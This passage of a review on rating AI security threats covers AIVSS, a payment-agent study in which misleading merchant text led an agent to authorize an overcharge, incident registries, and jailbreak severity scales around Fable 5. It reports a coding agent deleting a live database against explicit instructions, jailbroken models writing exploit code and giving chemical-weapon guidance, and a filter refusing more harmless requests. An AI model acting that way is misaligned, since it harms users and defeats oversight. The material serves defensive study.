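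Letting agentic factors only raise a score would avoid this problem. The agentic score could, for example, close part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, in proportion to its size. A flaw with a CVSS score of 10 would stay at 10, and one with a CVSS score of 5 and an agentic score of 6 would rise to 8. OWASP has continued to revise AIVSS, so a team should check which formula produced a published score before comparing it with scores from version 0.8 or later.

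AIVSS's averaging rule puts deployments A and B in the right order, but B's score changes little when the team restricts what B can do. Suppose the shared weakness has a CVSS score of 7.5 in both, and the agentic scores are 2 for A and 6 for B. AIVSS then gives 4.6 for A and 6.5 for B. If the team restricts where B can send mail and lowers the tool-use factor from 1 to 0.5, B's score falls only to 6.3. In the earlier FAIR calculation, the same change cut the expected loss by 96%. The team could use the mitigation factor to record a larger improvement, but it would have to choose the value itself.

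### AIVSS on a payment protocol

Aviv and colleagues applied AIVSS to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system that lets AI agents shop and pay on a user's behalf. The user or the agent signs a digital authorization for each purchase. The signature protects the authorization from later changes, but it doesn't protect the catalog pages and messages that influence the agent before the signing.

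The researchers found 48 threats across five architectures and scored each threat separately for every architecture it applied to. The simplest architecture has one shopping agent and one merchant agent, and others have teams of agents, a marketplace, or tools that both sides share. They rated eight threats high in at least one architecture and none critical.

The averaging rule affected this ranking. A replay attack, in which someone reuses a signed authorization to trigger another payment, has a CVSS score of 8.9. Planting misleading text that the agent reads before it prepares an authorization scores 8.3. AIVSS reverses the order. It rates the misleading text high, at 7.2, and replay medium, at 6.3 with single agents and 6.7 with teams of agents, because replay relies less on the language model. That may not make replay any less serious for a customer who pays twice.

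The researchers then demonstrated attacks based on all eight high-rated threats. They built their own test system because no complete public version of the protocol was available. In one attack, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50. A merchant's misleading terms and a manipulated price quote led the agent to prepare an authorization for up to $80, the user approved it, and the merchant charged $80. The demonstrations show that the high-rated threats are possible in the researchers' test system, but not that they are worse than the 40 lower-rated threats, which the researchers didn't test in the same way.

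Aviv and colleagues also checked whether other people would give similar scores. Eight raters from universities and industry each rated 15 threats, and their ratings produced the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). One agreement statistic was 0.98 out of 1, and another was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98).

This is better evidence of consistency than most AI scoring tools have, but the bands are wide. Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9, and changing an agentic factor from 0 to 1 moves the score by less than half a point, so raters could disagree about several factors and still reach the same band. The questionnaire also told raters which architecture to assume, and real teams might disagree about that too.

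A separate comparison tested how well STRIDE finds threats in such a system. STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to generate STRIDE threats, produced 124 entries for the five architectures. They fully covered 19 of the 48 threats in the researchers' catalog and partly covered 13, for a combined recall of 67%. No entry described a threat missing from the catalog. STRIDE-GPT did worst on accountability, where it missed four of seven threats, including gaps in the records needed to settle a dispute.

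The researchers gave STRIDE-GPT the same description of the protocol's stages and security properties that they had used for their own catalog, which may have raised its recall. On the other hand, a language model judged which threats matched, and nobody checked whether it had overlooked matches for the 16 threats counted as missed. Two outside experts confirmed only that these 16 were valid and did not duplicate the others.

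### Deployment inputs and tests against outcomes

The two newer STRIDE frameworks and the asset-centric method get facts about a deployment from the diagram or the analyst's description of the system. AIVSS turns some of those facts into numbers, but it has no input for the number of attacks or the loss from each successful one. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) goes further by starting with likelihood and impact, then adjusting the score for the sensitivity of the setting, the rules that apply, the system's technical exposure, the environment it runs in, and the risk that remains after defenses. A simulation then estimates how much the result could vary.

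These adjustments could give A and B very different scores. Someone also has to decide how much weight each adjustment deserves, and a wrong weight could move a threat up or down the list without anyone noticing. Muhammad and colleagues drew their 29 groups of weaknesses from more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents, so the categories are based on real failures, but testing the scores would require incidents they hadn't already used.

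None of the evaluations described here compares a tool's ranking with later attacks or losses, although researchers have made such comparisons for CVSS and EPSS. Until AI incident records are good enough for that, a test system like the one for payments could provide partial evidence. Researchers could score threats in two or more deployments, attack a random sample from every severity band with the same effort, and record the damage each successful attack would cause. If medium-rated attacks did as much damage as high-rated ones, the scores would be of little use for deciding what to fix.

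## What practitioners fear and what incident records show

A team without a record of later attacks can still compare its ranking with what other practitioners worry about, or with publicly known AI failures. These two kinds of evidence conflict on some of the best-known threats, including prompt injection.

### How much access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work directly with AI models or their data. The survey covered six attacks that researchers had studied heavily: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing and two ways of inferring facts about the training data. Each attack requires some kind of access; for example, an attacker needs access to the training data to poison it and to the model's answers to steal the model. Participants answered questions about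 the access that outsiders had to one of their own projects.

All six attacks were relevant in practice, but researchers had often assumed that outsiders could alter more of the training data, or send more queries, than companies allowed. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can access 1% of the training data, which is too little for most published poisoning attacks. An attack tree with leaf values taken from published research would overstate the risk to that company. But some poisoning attacks need very little access, so the company can't dismiss the risk altogether.

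Companies generally let outsiders both query a model and see its outputs, or allow neither. The email agent in deployment B fits neither pattern, because anyone can send it text but a stranger sees the output only if the agent replies. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey is a weak guide to products built on other companies' language models.

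*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, examined their fears more directly. Ordinary security problems such as weak access control and botnets seemed to worry participants more than attacks on models did. Participants who judged an attack irrelevant often did so because their application or deployment made it infeasible, so they were already ranking threats by deployment context without a formal method.

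Participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. They may have understood the danger better, or reading about an attack may make it seem more likely than it is. The survey did not record later attacks, so its data cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

### OWASP's vote and its incident count

The vote behind OWASP's 2026 top ten is more recent and covers products like deployments A and B. Hundreds of security experts contributed to the list, and this edition was the first to use incident data (OWASP, 2026). According to ReversingLabs, OWASP gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders chose these weights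 because they didn't want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the changes in rank and describes where the vote and the incidents differed.

| Entry | Practitioners' vote | Recorded incidents | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | High | High | 2 | 2 |
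| Excessive agency | High | High | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

Prompt injection would probably not have stayed first if OWASP had averaged the ranks with these weights. An entry that came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, while one that came second on both would average 2 and rank higher. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, which could have kept prompt injection first if it was far ahead in the vote.

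The weights also matter for misinformation. If it came ninth in the vote and second by incidents, its average rank would be 7.25 with OWASP's weights but 5.5 with equal ones. The published order mostly reflects the vote, so a team that wants to know what has gone wrong should look at the incident ranking separately.

Some people involved in the project may benefit if companies worry about AI security. Steve Wilson, who co-led it, is an executive at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*). Security vendors also sponsor the project. These interests are a reason to want other evidence, though they don't show that the vote is wrong.

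The incident count partly measures which flaws researchers find and report, because a vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has attacked them. The count also depends on how OWASP's classifiers labeled each incident. Prompt injection is a method of attack and information disclosure is a result, so an email that makes an agent leak a mailbox belongs under both. If the classifiers gave each incident only one label, they may have counted some prompt injections only as disclosure.

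### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP's explanation, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." The 2022 survey gives this some support, since organizations that had faced threats or expected to become targets had more defenses. But a low count alone can't support the explanation, because an attack nobody had attempted would also have a low count. OWASP would need to show that defenses are blocking many attempts. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful injections should become more common, and only limits on what the models can do would keep the damage down.

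Some attacks may also succeed but go unrecorded. EchoLeak needed no click from the victim, and ShadowLeak might have left no trace in the employer's logs. Misinformation is easier to notice because the false answer often appears on someone's screen. Misinformation could therefore rank near the top of an incident count and prompt injection near the bottom, even if both were equally common.

Practitioners may also overrate prompt injection because they hear so much about it. It has topped all three editions of OWASP's list, and the 2022 survey linked knowledge of attacks with concern about them. But participants in that survey worried more about ordinary security than about attacks on models, so practitioners don't always prioritize the newest threats.

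Finally, most of the harm may not have happened yet. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, also quoted by ReversingLabs, says that most applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, but that agents with memory and permissions had become the norm by 2026. If he is right, incidents from 2024 would be a poor guide to the danger from current products.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results if someone collects the right data.

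| Explanation | Attempts on each deployment | Successes where defenses are weak | Companies' own logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses suppress incidents | Many | Common | Many blocked attempts, few successes |
| Attacks go unrecorded | Many | Common | Many successes that never became public |
| Practitioners overrate the threat | Few | Rare | Few attempts of any kind |
| Harm is yet to come | Few now, but rising | Rare now, but rising with agents' permissions | Growth from year to year |

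Researchers could measure attempts by setting up decoy email agents with fake mail and no defenses. If 300 decoys ran for a year and none received a hostile email, researchers could be 95% confident that a similar mailbox has less than about a 1% chance of receiving one in a year. That would count strongly against the 100 attempts a year assumed for B, although an attacker who picks victims carefully might ignore a decoy. To find unrecorded attacks, auditors would have to search old logs at a random sample of companies, including those that believe nobody has attacked them.

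### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of events involving AI agents and related systems, disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and merged 115 duplicates among the 602 candidates they found. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked all 487 records. Because the second could see the existing labels, the check doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree.

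The registry separates harm to a real person or organization from a demonstration that harm is possible. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because no customer is known to have lost data. The table's last two columns cover only generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted.

| How the event became public | All records | With real harm | Generative agents that acted | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
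| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

More than half of the records cover flaws or demonstrations with almost no known victims. If OWASP's vulnerability databases have a similar mix, its incident ranking may reflect researchers' ability to break systems more than actual harm.

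Kumar and colleagues link 451 of the records to OWASP's separate top ten for agents, but 350 records have more than one label, and many of the labels came from fixed rules. They treat the labels as an index for finding similar cases and don't use them to rank causes by how common they are.

They also compared the registry with InjecAgent, a security benchmark that combines 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases. All the cases are prompt injections hidden in material that a tool returns, and they correspond to three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. None corresponds to the 92 failures without an attacker, so an agent that passes every test could still delete a company's files by mistake.

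AgentHarm is one of the benchmarks broader than InjecAgent, but it doesn't cover accidents either. It tests whether agents refuse harmful requests from their users, so its scenarios still require someone with bad intentions.

### Failures without an attacker

In the registry, 87 of the 184 events with real harm (47%) had no attacker. Among the events involving generative agents that acted, 34 of 81 (42%) had none. Including robots and other autonomous machines that don't use generative AI raises the share to 77 of 124 (62%). Whether accidents, meaning events with no attacker, make up most of the recorded harmful events therefore depends on which systems a researcher includes.

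*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger share of incidents with no attacker, 62 of the 72 with real-world harm (86%). It covers only events first reported since January 2025 in which a language model agent acted through a tool. The registry goes back further and has different inclusion rules, which may explain part of the difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the reported causes could produce the harm. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it many times not to change anything without permission. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. The researchers recreated the situation in two versions, one where the software's tests used the live database and one where they used a temporary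 database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one.

Across 108 such replications, agents built on five models repeated the original error in 18% to 33% of runs. When the researchers removed the reported cause, the rate was at most 1%. This is good evidence that the hazards are real and that newer models still miss them. It doesn't show how often agents encounter such hazards in ordinary use, because the researchers included them deliberately.

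For all five models, the replications without an attacker caused more harm than those with prompt injection. Defenses that look for injected instructions can't prevent the harm in the runs without an attacker, because those runs contain none. When the researchers required the user's confirmation or tracked where data was going, the agents caused no harm. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence also reduced harm, but a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard failed to prevent most of it.

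Accidents can change which fix a team should choose. Suppose B sends 20,000 replies a year and attaches another client's private file to one in 10,000 of them. At $50,000 per leak, the two expected leaks add $100,000 to B's expected yearly loss. Restricting B to approved recipients would cut expected attack losses from $250,000 to $10,000, but B could still send the wrong file to an approved client. Accidents would then cost up to ten times as much as attacks, and an attack tree would omit them.

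### Why counts don't give rates

The number of incidents on record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = deployments × incidents per deployment × share of incidents recorded.

Suppose a database lists 100 leaks in a year from document summarizers and 20 from email agents. If companies run 100,000 summarizers and 1,000 email agents, the recorded leak rates are 0.1% and 2%, so the rate for email agents is 20 times as high even though they had fewer leaks. If half of the summarizers' leaks become public but only a tenth of the email agents' leaks do, the true rates are 0.2% and 20%, and the rate for email agents is 100 times as high.

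Researchers who used the KEV catalog to test severity scores could compare its entries with a public list of flaws. AI incident databases have no such list of deployments, so Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates, compare vendors or judge how well defenses work. NASA's collection of voluntary aviation safety reports has the same problem and can't show how often events happen.

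The contents of a database also depend on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the registry's 336 records of generative agents that acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Without that site, the share of records with real harm rises from 24% to 31%. Companies that disclose flaws openly look worse than those that stay silent, and few people report successful defenses. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge.

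These biases can be mistaken for findings about risk. Among generative agents that acted, 8% of the records about assistants involve real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations by researchers, which almost never involve real harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy in the full registry the same mix of event types, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Some groups are too small for the adjusted figures to settle whether autonomy makes agents more dangerous, but the original gap is poor evidence that it does.

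Individual reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against more detailed sources and corrected 76 of them, usually to fix a number, a date or a model name. The sources contradicted two other records. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

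The registry can't show whether context-based rankings are right, because it lacks much of the context. None of its 487 records includes the agent's level of tool access, and the sources for 390 of them don't describe how any safeguards performed. The registry also has too few financial loss figures to analyze. A FAIR team couldn't get its frequency or loss estimates from these records.

The records are more useful for finding threats. A team could draw 50 cases at random from similar systems and check how many its attack tree or STRIDE analysis would have included. If the analysis missed 20, its recall on public cases would be 60%, and the team could use those 20 to decide which parts of the diagram to reconsider. In the Replit case, the missing part would be a line connecting the test software to the live database.

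## Rating jailbreaks of frontier models by severity

Companies that build frontier models (the most capable of their time) expect outsiders to keep finding jailbreaks, so they have to decide which weaknesses to fix first. In mid-2026 they had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. A dispute with the US government then pushed Anthropic to publish a draft scale modeled loosely on CVSS.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

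On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

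The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Most public information about the jailbreak therefore comes from Anthropic, whose product was in dispute.

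Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because other models could produce the same results. In its tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found the flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, frontier developers could release almost no new models.

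These tests show that the results in Amazon's report added little to what attackers already had, but not what Fable 5 could do with the same technique on software whose flaws the weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report. A government worried about national security might care more about the hardest flaw a technique could reveal than about those it has already revealed.

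Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new filter also rejects more harmless programming requests. Users face these extra refusals because of a jailbreak that Anthropic says gave attackers nothing new.

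### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, within days of the redeployment. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it has four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools and information already available? The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
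- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the same technique work on? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** once an attacker knows the technique, how much effort and skill with language models does a working attack take?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

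The rater adds up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is 0, the rater assigns CJS-0 without scoring the other axes. Output that is often wrong lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts.

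Raters may raise the resulting level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a new critical flaw in widely used software, the lack of any quick fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others. This rule stops a developer from lowering a high total afterward, but the developer can still score the axes low to begin with. If the rubric overestimates a danger, raters cannot correct the level.

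None of the axes records whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, which is the first thing an analyst considers in SSVC. Yet Anthropic's June 30 post gave active use against power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class. Under the draft, a rater would have to use discretion to account for active use.

### What the jailbreak adds

Anthropic's worked examples include three hypothetical jailbreaks that each lead a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021. The model does the same thing in all three, but two are rated higher because they are set in that month and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw. The third is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so its capability gain is 0 and its rating is CJS-0.

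A single jailbreak's rating can fall and then rise again. CJS doesn't use percentages, but illustrative success rates for one hacking task make the effect easier to see.

| | Success without the jailbreak | Success with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the model's launch | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| After weaker public models improve | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| After the jailbroken model also gains a tool for running code | 50% | 90% | 40 points |

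The new tool would probably raise the score for ease of weaponization too, because the model would do more of the attacker's work.

Attackers without the jailbreak now succeed ten times as often as before, so the world hasn't become safer even though the gain has fallen from 55 points to 10. The smaller gain means that fixing this jailbreak would prevent less harm, which a developer needs to know when choosing between fixes. A government deciding whether society is ready for such attacks needs the success rates themselves.

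Anthropic applies the same comparison when it decides what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models can find it too, and as high-risk if they can't. As competitors' models improve, some requests will move from high-risk to low-risk, so Anthropic will have to keep testing those models to keep its rules current.

Finding a known flaw such as Log4Shell is little evidence of capability gain, because a current model's training data may have included it. But a technique that has so far revealed only old flaws might reveal new ones in other code. A fairer test would give the jailbroken model and its weaker competitors the same code, with flaws that no public source describes.

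Raters must also decide which alternative tools to count. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. An attacker who needs only what Gemini 3.1 Pro can do has little reason to attack Fable 5. If raters count jailbroken competitors as available tools, one company's weak safeguards will lower the severity ratings for jailbreaks of another company's models.

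Suppose three companies' models can all do the same dangerous task, and one jailbreak works on all of them. Each company could argue that its own model's jailbreak adds nothing, since attackers could use the other two models. All three would then rate it CJS-0 and leave it unfixed, though fixing all three models would take the capability away from attackers. To avoid this, raters would have to compare the jailbreak with the tools that would remain after every affected company had fixed it. Anthropic's draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" as existing tools but leaves unclear whether these include other jailbroken models.

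### Deployment context

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that the four axes leave out what a jailbroken model can reach and do. The same jailbreak is a very different event in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's live systems.

This objection is only partly fair to CJS, which rates how much a model helps someone attack other people's systems. That attacker chooses their own targets and often uses their own tools. But the objection is a good reason for a company not to use CJS to prioritize its own fixes. In deployment B, the email agent, a critical jailbreak might matter little if only trusted employees can give the agent instructions. An attack that made the agent leak private mail would matter a great deal, even if it gave hackers no new capability and so rated CJS-0.

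Context affects misuse too. A technique that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking abilities would help a stranger a lot, but it would add little for an organization that already has Mythos 5. CJS gives the technique the same severity level in both cases. It measures severity rather than risk, because it has no input for how many people would try to misuse the model or how large the resulting losses would be.

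### Adding up the axes

Like DREAD, CJS adds up scores for quite different things. It avoids DREAD's problem with trivial leaks, though, because a high total can't raise the level of a jailbreak with no capability gain.

Adding scores can make sense when each level on a scale is several times as serious as the last. If each point on an axis triples the danger, two points multiply it by nine, so adding points is the same as multiplying the dangers. This works only if a point stands for the same multiple on every axis, and Anthropic's draft gives no evidence that one step in discoverability increases the danger as much as one step in capability gain.

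Because a higher score on one factor can offset a lower score on another, two jailbreaks with the same total, and so the same provisional level, may call for different responses. Suppose two jailbreaks score equally for breadth and ease of weaponization, but one scores two points higher for capability gain and the other two points higher for discoverability. The developer has some time to build a careful fix for the more powerful one if a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential. If the weaker one is already circulating online, releasing a rough fix today may be better than waiting until next month for a good one.

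### Who does the grading

Developers generally grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers often use unpublished rubrics and have a reason to give low ratings, since admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. One company might put a finding in its top category while another barely cares about it. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release. In its experience, companies listen but dispute how severe its findings are and set their own deadlines for fixes.

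Outside researchers aren't neutral either, because a higher rating can bring a larger reward or more attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose constraints on both sides. Developers would publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and a researcher who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule that expert only with its leaders' approval, and would include each such decision in its published statistics. Eventually an independent clearinghouse would rate the reports and notify every affected company at once. It would also be well placed to notice when several companies were each dismissing the same jailbreak because of the others.

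Secrecy makes ratings hard to check. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign nondisclosure agreements, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a technique before the fix would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree, and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. But they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix, and to tell governments and other affected companies about the jailbreaks they find.

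Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes close to this, although it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a finding without a nondisclosure agreement, publish it once they and Anthropic agree on the timing, and report it to other developers.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either have no program for reporting vulnerabilities or exclude jailbreaks from it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but it received only an automatic reply. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure program for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from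 a few examples. Whether a jailbreak can be fixed quickly would also affect its severity rating, since under CJS the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise the level.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example. In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the system as grading capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble the first three of Anthropic's axes.

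Ferreira's short list doesn't include discoverability, though that alone doesn't prove that the Forum dropped it. Without discoverability, a jailbreak's rating would stay the same when someone published the technique. This would make ratings more stable but a worse guide to how quickly a developer must act.

The clearer change is the scale's sponsor. A common scale from the Forum could make competing companies' ratings easier to compare, but the Forum's members make the models being rated. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, and suggests AIVSS as the most natural place for the scale. The blog's author, a founding member of AIVSS, admits to being biased.

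### Raters and real harm

Anthropic's draft doesn't report a test of whether different raters give the same jailbreak the same level, although the AIVSS study of payment agents included such a test. Small disagreements could matter, because two raters who differ by one point in the same direction on every axis end up four points apart. The Fable 5 dispute suggests that raters could disagree, but it doesn't measure how much they would disagree when using the same scale, because the government and Anthropic weren't using one.

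Researchers could test whether developers underrate jailbreaks of their own models by giving the same 30 jailbreak reports, with the models' names removed, to raters from developers, government and independent research groups. Developers would then rate the reports on their own models again with the names restored. If those ratings fell, that would be direct evidence of bias in self-grading.

The draft also has no data showing that a CJS-3 jailbreak leads to several times as much harm as a CJS-2. The closest public figures are in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates could help estimate how often attempts succeed, but they don't measure how much a successful attacker gains.

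Developers hold some of the missing data. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. After each jailbreak report, it could search those records for earlier uses of the same technique, then publish how many there were at each CJS level and how many were part of a real attack. The count would miss uses more than 30 days old and attacks that a customer finished on another system. Even so, if low-rated jailbreaks turned up in real attacks as often as high-rated ones, Anthropic would have good reason to change the scale.

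## Quantitative risk models of AI-assisted cyberattack

A jailbreak rating helps a developer decide which vulnerability to fix first, but it doesn't determine whether the model is too dangerous to release or how strong its safeguards need to be. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds for those decisions. They test what a model can do and add safeguards if a result exceeds a set level.

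### Thresholds for capability, not risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains why developers set thresholds for capabilities rather than for risk. A risk threshold would be based directly on the danger, but future risks are hard to estimate reliably, while a developer can at least test a capability. Two capabilities recur in members' thresholds: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human help. Some firms use STRIDE and MITRE ATT&CK, the catalog of attackers' methods, to work out which capabilities to test.

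AI developers' cyber thresholds are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets," whereas Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale." A model could therefore cross the first without crossing the second. Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy, though it still tests for cyber capabilities.

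Many thresholds also refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, reach or number of attempts due to AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) objects that these words leave too much to interpretation and that many developers measure uplift against earlier AI models. If ten successive models each raise expected harm by 10% over the previous one, no single release looks significant, but expected harm ends up at 2.6 times its original level.

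The law calls for more than a capability test. The EU's Code of Practice calls on developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define those methods, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they deal with them. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and a score on a hacking test doesn't estimate either of those harms.

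### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a method for producing such numbers in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want to support claims of the form "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion." The method has six steps:

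1. Choose a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break its risk into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. This is the baseline.
4. Choose a benchmark as an indicator of AI capability.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task.
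6. Put the estimates into a Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation to get a range of yearly losses.

The factors combine by multiplication:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

This is FAIR's calculation with the number of attempts split into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, so that the model can separate growth in one from growth in the other. Because the factors are multiplied together, small increases in each can add up to a large increase in expected loss. Suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raises those figures to 130 groups, 60 attempts, 3% and $600,000, the expected loss nearly triples to about $140 million, even though no single factor rises by more than half.

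FAIR usually describes one organization's losses, whereas SaferAI's models cover losses worldwide. A company could multiply its FAIR estimate by SaferAI's uplift figure, but only if AI helps attackers against that company about as much as against everyone else.

### Why SaferAI didn't draw full attack trees

SaferAI considered using attack trees to estimate an attack's chance of success but rejected them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which applies SaferAI's method to cyberattacks, argues that a tree for one typical network would not represent the variety of real ones. Data on particular network setups are also sparse, and a full tree would need more estimates than experts could supply.

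They used the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK instead, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. Each scenario includes only the tactics an attacker needs, and the attacker must succeed at all of them, so the tactics are in effect joined by an AND node. Some tactics split into techniques, which are joined by an OR node if the attacker can try them all, or by a CHOICE node if the attacker can try only one.

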